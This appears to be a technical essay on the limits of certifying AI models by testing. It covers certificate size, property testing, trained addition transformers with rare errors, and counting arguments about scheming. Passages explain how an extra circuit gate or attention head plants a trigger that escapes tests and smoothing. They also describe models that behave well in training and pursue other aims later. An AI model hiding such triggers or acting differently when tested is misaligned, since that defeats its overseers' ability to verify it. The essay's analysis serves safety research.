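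With L = 20, a model can go from good to bad when one of its d input numbers changes by a twentieth of its range. The tester then needs 10ᵈ queries, which is 1,000 for three input numbers and ten billion for ten. A small black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 input numbers, so she would need 10⁷⁸⁴ queries.

If L were below 2, a single query in the middle would be enough in any number of dimensions. But such a model would be of little use for most tasks. "Delete the file" and "don't delete the file" differ by one word and call for opposite actions, so a language model that follows instructions has to change its behaviour abruptly. Training therefore favours models that violate the restriction.

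Randomised smoothing limits how quickly a model's output changes as its input changes, by adding random noise to the input many times and combining the responses. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain why this is not an effective defence against a planted backdoor. Smoothing works if the model is right on most inputs near the original, but an attacker can make it wrong on all of them. In 784 dimensions, a region a tenth as wide as the whole space in every direction contains only 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the space's volume, so a trigger can survive smoothing and still be far too rare for random queries to find.

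### Certificate size

Restrictions such as low degree limit what kind of function a model computes. A result from research on teaching seems to support the idea that limiting only the number of possible models would be enough for a certificate. In that setting, a helpful teacher knows the right hypothesis and picks examples that let a learner exclude all the others.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, define the *certificate size* of a hypothesis as the smallest number of labelled examples that single it out within a given class. (A labelled example is an input together with the correct response.) Every finite class C contains at least one hypothesis whose certificate size is at most

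log₂ |C|.

The proof narrows the class C to one hypothesis by repeated halving. An input on which the remaining hypotheses disagree splits them into groups by response, and the smallest group contains at most half of them. Keeping only that group and repeating leaves one hypothesis after at most log₂ |C| steps. The chosen inputs, labelled with the remaining hypothesis's responses, exclude every other hypothesis in the class.

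For a given architecture, a network with a billion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(16 billion) possible weight settings. So at least one function that the architecture can compute has a certificate of at most 16 billion queries, which would take about six months to run at a thousand queries a second.

The proof constructs its hypothesis by keeping the smaller group at each step, and the one that survives may be useless or dangerous. A tester, however, has to certify the model that training produced. In the 40-digit example, the smaller group after querying any string *s* contains only the model that misbehaves on *s*, so halving ends after one query with a backdoored model. Every backdoored model in that space has a certificate size of 1, because its misbehaviour identifies it, while the clean model's certificate size is 2⁴⁰. The average certificate size over the whole space is just under 2.

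*Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (2017) distinguishes the smallest certificate size in a class, which is the best case, from the largest, which is Goldman and Kearns's classical measure. The logarithmic bound applies to the best case. For a model we did not choose, we can safely assume only the largest size, which can be large even when the class is small. Certificate sizes can also change enormously when the class grows slightly, as Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show by adding a single gate to a circuit.

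The VC dimension is a more refined measure of a class. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class's members can produce every possible combination of good and bad responses, and it largely determines how many examples a learner needs to predict well on average. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) discusses an open conjecture that every finite class of VC dimension *d* has a member whose certificate size is at most proportional to *d*. The best proven bound is proportional to *d*². Both bounds again apply only to the member that is easiest to certify. The space with the 40-digit triggers is very easy to learn but as hard as possible to certify. Its VC dimension is 1, the lowest possible for a class with more than one function, because none of its models misbehaves on two strings.

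A low VC dimension does help with a different kind of defence, in which the defender decides whether one given input is the trigger. Christiano and colleagues study this problem. Their defender uses random examples of the model's behaviour to make many predictions of what the response should be, then compares the majority prediction with the actual response. Suppose that the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger and changes the function on at most a share ε of inputs. They prove that, if computing time is ignored, the defender can almost always succeed when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. In the 40-digit example, the prediction is nearly always "good", so the defender can protect users by noticing the trigger when someone uses it, although this does not certify the model beforehand.

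### What property testing adds

Each of the certificates above takes its restriction for granted. Property testing can check some restrictions by experiment, at least approximately. A test by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld checks whether a function *f* is a parity function. It draws two random strings *x* and *y*, adds them digit by digit modulo 2, and checks whether

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y),

again modulo 2. A parity function always passes. A function that differs from every parity function on at least a share ε of inputs fails each round with probability at least ε. To detect such functions with 95% confidence at ε = 1%, the tester needs about 300 rounds, or 900 queries, whether the strings have 40 digits or 40 million.

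*Distribution-Free Testing Lower Bounds for Basic Boolean Functions* (Glasner and Servedio, 2009) lists many other classes with tests whose number of queries depends only on ε. These include low-degree polynomials and linear threshold functions, which return 1 when a weighted sum of the digits is large enough. So a tester can check that a model is *close* to such a class rather than assume it.

However, she can't establish that it belongs to the class exactly. If someone changes a parity function's output on one string of 40 digits, a round of the test can detect the change only if *x*, *y* or *x* + *y* is that string, which has probability at most 3 in 2⁴⁰. The restriction to parity functions was supposed to exclude such exceptions, since two parity functions can't differ on only one string, but a property test doesn't rule them out.

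Closeness also depends on how much each input counts. The tests that Glasner and Servedio list measure distance as if all inputs were equally likely. They prove that if an unknown distribution sets the weight of each input instead, testing for linear threshold functions takes a number of queries that grows at least as fast as (*n*/log *n*)^(1/5), where *n* is the number of digits. For monotone functions, whose output never falls from 1 to 0 when a digit rises from 0 to 1, the number grows exponentially. Parity functions and low-degree polynomials can still be tested with a number of queries that doesn't depend on *n*.

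For systems with memory, a certificate can also depend on how the tester reaches her samples. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Must a Test Explore?*, study code that stores several yes-or-no variables. Testers often run a random series of writes and then check simple laws, for instance that reading a variable returns the value just written. If every series has the same length, code can satisfy all the laws at every sample and still differ from every correct version on some operation in half the samples. If each series instead starts in the same state and stops at a random time, checking the laws is enough to certify that the code is close to correct. For *m* variables, the number of samples needed is at most proportional to *m*² log(*m*)/ε.

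Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, apply property testing to neural networks, but their tester reads weights instead of responses. The question is whether a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units returns 0 on every input. Answering this exactly is NP-hard even with access to all the weights, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their tester reads only a small sample of weights, whose size does not depend on the size of the network. It rejects networks that would return 0 on nearly all inputs only if more than a share ε of their weights were changed. Czumaj and Sohler also construct networks that this tester rejects easily, but for which someone trying random inputs would need exponentially many to see a non-zero output.

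Looking at weights can thus reveal failures that random queries would miss. But this tester, too, may accept a network that returns 0 on all but a few inputs.

### Enforcing a restriction from outside

If a model is close to a parity function, a developer can build a system around it that has no trigger. To get the response to *x*, the system draws a random string *r* and returns *f*(*x* + *r*) + *f*(*r*). For an exact parity function, this equals *f*(*x*). If *f* is wrong on a share ε of strings, each of the two queries gets a wrong answer with probability ε, so the result is wrong with probability at most 2ε, even if *x* itself is the trigger. Repeating this with new random strings and taking the majority makes errors very rare. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes using the property test to discard programs with many errors and this correction to fix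 the few errors that remain.

Goldwasser and colleagues use this idea against backdoors. They assume that the *correct* answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and prove that a system with only query access to a model can then remove backdoors without detecting them. They prove a similar result for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The restriction applies to the task, so an attacker who builds the model cannot violate it. It holds for tasks such as fitting a line to noisy data, but it is hard to see how a model's replies to random prompts could be used to work out the right reply to a request for legal advice.

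A developer can also restrict the inputs. Suppose a model decides on applications made through a form with 20 yes-or-no boxes, and a program short and simple enough for people to check passes it only the 20 answers. If the developer also fixes the model's random choices and clears its memory after each form, there are only about a million possible inputs. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second takes 17 minutes, though it would take 35 years with 40 boxes. Once every input has been tested, the certificate holds whatever function the network computes.

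## What if the hypothesis space is slightly too small?

A limit on a model's degree or number of states can make a certificate small enough to be practical, but only if the tester gets the limit right. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, whose definition of certificate size appears above, studied hypothesis spaces slightly larger than the tester assumed. They found that allowing one extra component in a circuit can increase the certificate from a few hundred examples to every possible input.

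The problem comes from *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI systems should learn to reason correctly on every input, not just on average. The paper concedes that this is hard to verify. For a network that compares two *m*-bit integers, a tester might have to try all 2²ᵐ pairs. If she knew that the network computed either "greater than" or "greater than or equal to", she would need only one query with equal integers, such as 5 and 5. If she picked 20-bit integers at random, only about one query in a million would contain an equal pair and distinguish the two functions.

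### One extra gate

The main theorem concerns threshold circuits, which are simple relatives of neural networks. A threshold gate outputs 1 if the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by a whole-number weight, reaches a set threshold. Its inputs can be digits of the circuit's input or outputs of earlier gates, and the final gate's output is the circuit's answer. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to answer.

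For example, two gates can compute whether a string of 40 digits contains either exactly one 1 or only 1s. The first gate outputs 1 if the string has at least two 1s. The final gate counts the 1s, subtracts 39 if the first gate outputs 1, and outputs 1 if the result is at least 1.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that this function's certificate size among circuits with at most two gates is exactly 862. The certificate consists of the string of 0s, the string of 1s, the 40 strings with a single 1, the 780 with two 1s and the 40 with a single 0. If any of these strings were left out, some wrong circuit would pass the test.

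If the circuit might have three gates, the tester needs all 2⁴⁰ strings, because an added gate can detect any single string *s*. The new gate gives weight 1 to each digit that is 1 in *s* and weight −1 to each digit that is 0, so only *s* reaches a threshold equal to the number of 1s in *s*. The final gate gives the new gate's output a weight large enough to outweigh all its other inputs. The resulting circuit gives the wrong answer on *s* and agrees with the original on every other string.

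There is one such circuit for each *s*, and no two of them err on the same string. Ruling out each one therefore takes a separate query, by the counting argument used earlier for triggers. A tester who assumed two gates and ran her 862 queries would have excluded 862 of these lookalikes, leaving more than a trillion.

In the general theorem, the extra gate checks only *t* of the *n* input digits and overrides the answer on every input with a particular pattern in those *t* places, using whichever answer is wrong on at least half of those inputs. Each input has only one of the 2ᵗ possible patterns, and a certificate needs at least one example for each pattern, so it needs at least 2ᵗ examples. This holds for every function that a circuit with *s* gates and depth at least 2 can compute, if the hypothesis space also includes circuits of the same depth with *s* + 1 gates.

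One gate is enough because a threshold gate can read all the digits at once. If each gate can read only two inputs, checking *t* digits and overriding the answer takes up to 2*t* + 2 extra gates, or 82 for a 40-digit string. With 20 extra gates, the same construction can check only nine digits, which gives a lower bound of only 512 examples for a certificate. The harm from slightly underestimating the model's size therefore depends on what each component can do.

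### One extra attention head

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar theorem for transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called coordinates, for each position in its input. Its attention heads move information between positions. Suppose a transformer computes some yes-or-no function of *n* binary digits. If the hypothesis space also includes transformers with one more head in the last layer and six more coordinates at each position, a certificate for that function must include all 2ⁿ inputs.

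The construction works like the extra gate. Four of the new coordinates hold a code that marks whether the position belongs to the trigger pattern and, if so, whether its digit matches. The new head gives mismatches the highest priority, so it outputs 0 if there are any and 1 if every digit in the pattern matches. The remaining two coordinates each hold a copy of this output. If the output is 1, the last step adds or subtracts the largest number the model can represent, once for each copy, which forces the answer to yes or no.

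These transformers are idealised, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to any deployed language model. Their heads attend only to the positions with the highest score and average them equally, whereas heads in ordinary transformers give every position some weight. The table that turns their inputs into coordinates also has a separate entry for every combination of digit and position, and the construction stores the trigger pattern there. Realistic transformers are probably not much easier to certify, though, because a single unit in an ordinary network can check for an exact 40-digit string, as the ReLU example above showed.

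### Spare capacity

The theorem is just as much of a problem for a developer who knows exactly how large her model is and so has no reason to set the limit too low. Suppose her hypothesis space includes every function that the model's architecture can compute. If a transformer with one fewer head and six fewer coordinates could compute the same function as her model, the certificate for that function consists of every input, so only functions that need the architecture's full capacity can have small certificates.

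This is consistent with the earlier result that every finite class contains at least one hypothesis with a small certificate. In the class of circuits with up to three gates, such a hypothesis must need all three.

To have any hope of a small certificate, the developer would therefore have to show that no slightly smaller model could do the same job, and even that would not guarantee one. A model with no spare capacity would also be an odd goal, since developers usually want some.

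### Allowing some mistakes

A tester might settle for an approximate certificate, which excludes only hypotheses that make more than a certain number of mistakes (the tolerance), rather than every other hypothesis. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show that whether this helps depends on how the tester sets the tolerance.

Suppose she allows up to 1,000 mistakes among the 2⁴⁰ strings. If the extra gate checks 29 digits, each override affects 2,048 strings and gives the wrong answer on at least 1,024 of them, which is more than she allows. There are 2²⁹ such overrides, no two of which share a string, so she still needs at least 2²⁹ examples, or about 537 million. More generally, if the number of mistakes allowed grows only polynomially with the input length, the number of examples she needs still grows exponentially.

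Bounding the error *rate* at a fixed level takes far fewer examples. Circuits with up to three threshold gates can compute at most about 2⁵⁰⁴⁵ functions of 40 digits. About 350,000 examples are enough, by the formula for random queries, to exclude with 95% confidence all those that are wrong on more than 1% of strings. But a function that remains could still be wrong on up to 1% of the 2⁴⁰ strings, which is about 11 billion. Each additional digit doubles the number of mistakes allowed, while the number of examples needed grows only polynomially. As before, a low failure rate offers little protection against someone who knows an input on which the model fails.

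### Transformers that check addition

The theorems show that lookalikes exist, but not that training produces them, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small transformers to recognise correct addition. Each model receives two binary numbers and a proposed sum, and should accept only if the sum is correct. Two threshold gates can do this task. One outputs 1 if the proposed sum is too large, and the final gate rejects the sum if it receives that 1 or if the sum is too small. A third gate could make the circuit accept any proposed sum whenever the first number is, say, 13.

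The researchers trained 150 transformers, each with about 205,000 parameters, for each of three operand lengths (8, 10 and 12 bits). During training, the models also learned to predict intermediate results such as carries, but in testing they received only the two numbers and the proposed sum. The researchers tested each pair of numbers with the correct sum and with every sum that had exactly one wrong digit, which makes 12 examples per pair at 10 bits.

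To be accepted, a model had to make no errors on two fixed checks, one with pairs from the training data and one with pairs kept out of training. At 10 and 12 bits, each check contained 20,000 pairs. (At 8 bits, the second contained 3,277.) All 150 models at each length passed. The researchers then tested them on a further quarter of all possible pairs, which they had also kept out of training:

| Operand length | Held-out examples | Models with errors, out of 150 | Median errors among those models | Median as an error rate |
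|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 | 2 | 12 per million |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 | 1.6 per million |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 | 0.26 per million |

It isn't surprising that the checks missed these errors. A 12-bit model with the median error rate would pass a random check of 280,000 examples about 93% of the time. The number of faulty models rises with operand length, but this doesn't show that longer additions are inherently harder to learn. The two checks covered about 4% of all pairs at 10 bits and 0.24% at 12 bits, so they were less likely to catch a faulty model at 12 bits. The held-out test was also larger there, so it could reveal rarer errors.

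The faulty models rarely made the same mistakes. At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models erred on the same held-out example, so a test needs at least ten examples to expose them all. Ten are enough, but a tester can choose them only after finding the errors. At 12 bits, 40 of the 44 faulty models shared no errors with one another, and the smallest test that exposes all 44 has 40 examples. A tester who built a new test from the known errors would therefore have little reason to expect it to catch the next faulty model.

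Random sampling is far less efficient. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis calculate that a tester would need 3,010,601 of the 3,145,728 examples at 10 bits for a 95% chance of exposing all ten models. The number is this high because at least one of the ten made only a single error, and a 95% chance of finding one particular example requires drawing 95% of the pool. Exposing a model with five errors, the median, with the same probability would take about 1.4 million examples.

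### Where the errors are

A tester who knew where errors were likely could do better than sampling randomly from all the examples. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis tried a smaller set of only the correct sums and those with an error in one of the three highest digits. At 10 bits, this set has a third of the examples but includes 90.3% of the inputs on which any model erred. At 12 bits, it includes 80.0%. Random sampling from this set works better than from the full set, but the tester still has to try a large share of it, and one of the faulty 12-bit models made no errors in it.

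Errors in other addition models have followed clearer patterns. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Price, Zaremba and Sutskever trained an earlier kind of network to add binary numbers. It was right on more than 99% of random examples much longer than those it had trained on, but it often failed when a carry had to pass through many digits. A random carry continues for *k* digits with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so random tests would not reveal a failure that appears only after 20 or more digits, though anyone who has learned long addition might think to test a long carry. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports the same weakness in a transformer, which its developers fixed by adding more long carries to the training data.

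Large language models have also made systematic errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2025 or earlier to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Lining up the two numbers wrongly and making carrying mistakes accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's. In the carrying mistakes, the model carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10. These mistakes looked largely independent, with about the same probability in each column that added up to 9 or 10. If that probability were 0.1%, a sum with 100 of these columns would go wrong about 10% of the time, so a tester could detect the weakness with a few dozen well-chosen sums.

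A rule based on carries might also predict many of the small transformers' errors, but someone who tests only long carries and borderline columns could still miss a model that fails on one ordinary pair of numbers.

The design of these transformers does restrict the hypothesis space usefully. Each model computes its own sum without access to the proposed one. It then compares the two digit by digit and combines the mismatches into a single score, which rises if any mismatch rises. If a model accepts the correct sum and rejects every sum with one wrong digit, each wrong digit must raise the score, so the model also rejects every sum with several wrong digits. For 10-bit numbers, 12 examples are therefore enough to check all 2,048 proposed sums for a given pair. About 12.6 million examples would certify a model on all 2.1 billion possible inputs. At a thousand queries a second, that takes three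 and a half hours instead of 25 days.

The tester can rely on this restriction because it comes from the program around the learned weights, and she can read that program. But the restriction doesn't limit how the model adds, so she still has to try every pair of numbers, and each extra bit per number quadruples the number of pairs.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes a more drastic way to narrow the hypothesis space. The method trains a network, uses a fixed rule to extract a discrete model from it, and verifies that this model agrees exactly with the intended algorithm. The certificate covers the extracted model, but extending it to the network requires further assumptions about how closely the two correspond.

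### From possible models to trained ones

The addition experiment supports the theorems in one important respect, by showing that ordinary training can produce the lookalikes they describe. The trained models passed hundreds of thousands of checks but were wrong on a handful of inputs, mostly different ones for each model. Nobody planted these errors, and they occurred even though the researchers had taught the models the intermediate steps.

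But the experiment is far too small to confirm an exponential law. It covers three operand lengths and one design, on a task small enough to test exhaustively. Most models, including 106 of the 150 at 12 bits, made no errors on the held-out data. The errors also don't resemble a backdoor, in which a recognisable pattern reliably changes the model's behaviour.

The theorems count every function an architecture can compute, including one for each possible trigger. Training might produce nearly all of these functions so rarely that a tester could ignore them, or it might make some kinds of error more likely, and she could learn to look for those. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier than their bounds suggest.

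## Can knowledge of how the model was trained supply the missing restriction?

Training is more likely to produce some of the networks an architecture can express than others, so a tester may have good reason to ignore most lookalikes. How much she can conclude depends on how rare lookalikes are among trained models and whether anyone can find that out.

### Counting arguments

The debate about this has mostly concerned scheming, meaning behaving well in training in order to pursue some other aim later. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses a counting argument for expecting it. A model that behaves well because it has the intended aim must have a fairly specific aim, whereas many different long-term aims could give a schemer a reason to behave well. So there are "more" schemers among the models that score highly in training, and, other things being equal, we should expect training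 to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, which gives scheming substantial weight because there are many routes to it.

Critics reply that the same reasoning would also rule out ordinary generalisation. Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training data, and nearly all of them are wrong on nearly every problem outside it. If training chose among these functions at random, the network would have learned nothing beyond its examples, but it generalised to new problems.

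The architecture doesn't rule out the bad functions, but ordinary training rarely produces them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on everything else. They were nearly perfect in training but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks had weights close to those it produced. The critics conclude that we can't predict which models will arise by counting the possible ones. They put the chance that scheming will emerge unintentionally at perhaps 0.1% or less.

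Defenders of counting arguments reply that we should count settings of the weights rather than functions. Training sets the weights, and many settings can compute the same function. A simple function leaves most of the weights free to vary, so it may correspond to far more settings than a complicated one. Counting settings can therefore predict that networks will learn to add, but it might still favour schemers if scheming is simpler to implement than the intended aim. The critics respond that nobody knows how to do this count for a real network. Carlsmith's own reply doesn't assume that all possibilities are equally likely. He argues that if a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants and about a hundred others, it is reasonable to take seriously the possibility that Bob ate at a Chinese one, even though Bob didn't choose at random.

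The critics seem right that a uniform count is a poor guide to what training produces. But their evidence is about networks that fail on at least half of new inputs, while a lookalike may fail on only one in a trillion. An accuracy of 98.5% is compatible with such rare failures, and ordinary training did produce rare errors in some of the 150 small transformers described above. Good generalisation also doesn't establish a model's aim, since the agent that ran past the coin had generalised well to new levels of the usual kind. And if someone plants a backdoor through the training data, training's tendency to fit its data helps the attacker.

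### What a prior does to a test result

The two sides disagree about the prior probability that a trained model has the hidden property. Call this π, and let *d* be the probability that a test detects the property if it is present. If clean models always pass, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model which has passed still has the property:

π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π).

With π = 0.01 and *d* = 0.95, this is about 0.0005. If the test would detect the property only one time in a million, the probability stays at 0.01.

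| Prior probability | After passing a test with d = 0.95 | With d = 0.5 | With d = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.0005% | 0.005% | 0.01% |

An untested model with a 0.01% prior probability of having the hidden property is less likely to have it than a model with a 1% prior that has passed the best of these tests. When the test is weak, a low final probability has to come almost entirely from a low prior.

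A single value of *d* can also hide large differences in how often the test catches different models. Suppose the prior is 1%, split equally between models that the test would catch 95% of the time and models with rare triggers, which it would catch one time in a million. A pass then lowers the probability only to about 0.53%, and models with rare triggers account for 95% of what remains. Further tests of the same kind would hardly lower it.

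### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same difficulty with priors. They can rarely justify a complete probability distribution over failure rates, but they may be able to justify one or two claims about it. In conservative Bayesian inference, they consider every prior that fits those claims and report the least favourable conclusion that any of these priors supports.

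Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is at least a hundred times safer than that. The worst prior that fits this belief puts the 90% on a car exactly a hundred times safer. It puts the other 10% on a car very slightly worse than human drivers, because that is the unacceptable car that testing would find hardest to expose. If *p* is the human rate and ε is a hundredth of it, then after *n* miles without a death her confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is about

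0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 e^(−(p − ε)n)).

This reaches 95% after 69 million miles. The classical calculation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million. If her initial confidence is only 10%, she needs 476 million, so a partial prior can either reduce or increase the testing needed. No amount of driving would justify claiming that the car is *more* than a hundred times safer, because nothing in her prior beliefs supports that.

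Filling in the rest of the prior for convenience can greatly change how many tests an assessor needs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider an assessor who wants 99% confidence that a program will handle its next 46 tasks. If she treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 tasks without failure are enough. If she keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst within each range, she needs 46,861.

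The method can also allow for software that has no faults at all. Suppose the assessor's only belief is that the probability of this is θ. Salako and Muhammad give a formula for this case, which Strigini and Povyakalo had studied earlier. After *k* uses without failure, the probability of *m* more is at least the smallest value, over all possible failure rates *x*, of

(θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^(k+m)) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^k).

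For θ = 90%, this guarantees a 97.4% chance that the next *k* uses will also go well. The guarantee falls to 90.5% for the next 100*k* uses and approaches 90%, the prior, as *m* grows without limit. Testing therefore adds nothing to her confidence that the program will *never* fail, since the remaining 10% of the probability might all belong to programs whose failures are too rare for her test to find. A popular language model soon receives far more prompts than its developers tested, so a claim about all its future use would depend mainly on θ.

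Zhao and colleagues show that the most conservative prior for one claim can be too optimistic for another, so an assessor has to work out a new one for each claim. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) also find that logs that record failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

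### Where the prior could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor could base her initial confidence on the fraction of similar systems, with similar evidence in their favour, that turned out after long use to be free of the relevant faults. She could also rely on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car.

A track record is harder to compile for hidden triggers. The assessor would need to know which earlier models had none, and years of use reveal only the triggers that somebody happened to hit. She would also need a reason to think that the next model resembles the earlier ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) extends the no-free-lunch theorems to learning from past learning problems. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, the solutions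 to earlier problems provide no information about the solution to the next. Nobody has to accept that assumption, but the result shows that a track record can't be the ultimate source of a prior.

Updates also weaken a track record. Suppose the car in the example above has driven its 69 million miles and the company then releases a new version. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no less safe, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs another 19 million miles without a death. If she is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the original version needed. This is because her 90% confidence in the safety target applied to the old version, and she believes only that the new one is probably no less safe.

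### Testing the training process

A developer could study the training algorithm by running it instead of relying on history. In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) distinguish two questions that researchers often treat as one: how well a particular trained model performs, and how well the algorithm performs on average over random training data, random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training) and random test examples. The first is easy to answer with held-out examples, but the second is much harder to answer without assumptions.

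Their tester can't read the training code, but she can run the algorithm as often as she likes, on real or invented data, and inspect every resulting model completely. She has *N* real examples, and the algorithm trains on *n* at a time. She wants to show that its average error rate is below τ, with at most a probability α of saying so wrongly. Suppose that the algorithm in fact never errs, although the worst possible model would be wrong on every example. For large datasets with infinitely many possible data points, Luo and Barber's theorem then limits her chance of success to about

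α / (1 − τ)^(N/n).

The exponent N/n is the number of separate training sets that her data could fill. With α = 5% and τ = 1%, data for one training set give her at most a 5.05% chance of approving this perfect algorithm, barely better than approving at random 5% of the time. Data for a hundred training sets raise the limit to 13.7%, and she needs about 300 before the bound allows near-certain approval. This is the rule of three again, with complete training sets in place of single queries. Cross-validation and other ways of reusing the data can't do much better than training one model on each separate batch, testing each model on one new example and counting the errors.

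Knowing something about the algorithm could help. An algorithm is *stable* if small changes to its training data rarely change its predictions much. If it is extremely stable, all its models perform about equally well, so testing one is enough. But Luo and Barber prove that weaker stability does not change the limit.

The developer can't easily test for stability either. In *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, Luo and Barber (2024) consider a tester who wants to show that adding one training example changes a prediction noticeably with probability at most δ. Even if the algorithm is perfectly stable, her chance of success is at most α/(1 − δ)^r, where *r* is the number of full training runs she can do. For δ = 1% she again needs about 300 runs. The proof uses lookalikes of the algorithm that behave normally except on certain random seeds, so she can't rule them out without trying enough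 seeds. Luo and Barber suggest that testers might do better when they know partly how the algorithm works, for example if a complex network only prepares the inputs for a simple regression.

### Training many copies

The same arithmetic applies to a hidden property that appears in a fraction *p* of training runs. A developer who trains 299 copies with different random seeds, and establishes that none of them has the property, can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1%. To show that *p* is below one in a million, she would need about three million copies. At a hypothetical $100 million per run, the 299 copies alone would cost about $30 billion, and they would still leave a chance of up to 1% that the model she releases has the property.

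She also has to be able to recognise the property. If her test would find it in an affected copy with probability *d*, then *k* clean results bound *p* only by about 3/(*kd*). With *d* = 95%, she needs about 315 copies instead of 299. With *d* at one in a million, she should expect 299 clean results even if *every* copy has the property, so training many copies can't make up for a test that would miss the property in each of them.

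The model she releases must also come from the same process as the copies. If someone tampers with the final run or she changes its training data, the frequency among the copies doesn't apply to the released model. Training hundreds of small models would cost less, and she might be able to test them exhaustively, but she would then have to assume that large models have the property no more often than small ones. That assumption is doubtful for properties such as scheming, which may require abilities that small models lack.

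### How far research on inductive bias has come

A developer could avoid training so many copies if she understood training well enough to predict what it produces. A learning algorithm's *inductive bias* is its tendency to produce one function rather than others that fit the data equally well. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the architecture, the optimiser and the order of the training data among the sources of this bias. It warns that in the worst case the bias could favour a model that behaves just like an aligned one during training but pursues harmful goals once deployed.

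Much of the research concerns a bias towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues (2025), whose work Sterkenburg discusses, set the weights of a small network at random and looked at which functions it computed. Functions with short descriptions came up more often, and this hardly depended on how they drew the weights. If real-world data also have simple structure, this bias would help explain why networks generalise so well.

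A simplicity bias seems to make triggers less likely, since "behave well" is shorter than "behave well except on this string". *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, an early online essay on AI safety, mentions such a bias as a possible solution for hypothesis spaces like the one in the 40-digit example, but leaves open whether it works.

A calculation for that example suggests that a preference for simpler models gives only limited help. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a model's prior probability. Describing a model with a trigger takes 40 extra bits to specify the string and some number *c* of bits for the rule that makes it an exception. Each of these models is then 2^(40+c) times less likely than the clean one, but there are 2⁴⁰ of them, so together they are only 2ᶜ times less likely. The probability that the model has some trigger therefore depends on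 *c* and not on the trigger's length. If *c* is 10, that probability is about one in a thousand. A developer would need to know *c* for real training, and the research described here does not provide it.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more exact account of how simplicity competes with accuracy. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to a choice between a simple but misaligned solution and a complex but aligned one. Let the simple solution have an average loss that is higher by *a*, and a complexity (the "local learning coefficient") that is lower by *b*. After *n* training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is approximately

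b ln n − a n.

If *a* is 0.001 and *b* is 10, the simple solution is more probable until about 117,000 examples, after which the more accurate one is. But if the training data never distinguish the two solutions, *a* is zero and more data only make the simpler one more probable. With *b* = 1 and a million examples, the odds in its favour are about a million to one. A proof that the well-behaved solution is simpler would therefore very strongly restrict what training produces. If the misaligned solution is simpler, the same formula gives us reason to expect training to produce that one instead.

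Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think the second possibility is realistic, because human values involve many special rules and exceptions, and a shortcut that works on most training inputs may be simpler. But most results in the theory describe ideal Bayesian learning rather than the step-by-step adjustment of weights that developers use. There is some evidence that the two are similar. Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a regression task and found that the models first approached a simpler solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the data. Reinforcement learning, in which a model's own actions affect the data it learns from, is a further challenge.

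Ebtekar and colleagues propose a more general standard, Solomonoff's weighted average of all programs, adjusted to favour programs that are short given everything the learner can already access. They prove that another predictor can do much better only to the extent that it already contains information about the data. They regard the evidence that modern AI systems approximate this ideal as preliminary. Even a perfect approximation would not rule out a rare failure, as the earlier bound of 41 bits showed.

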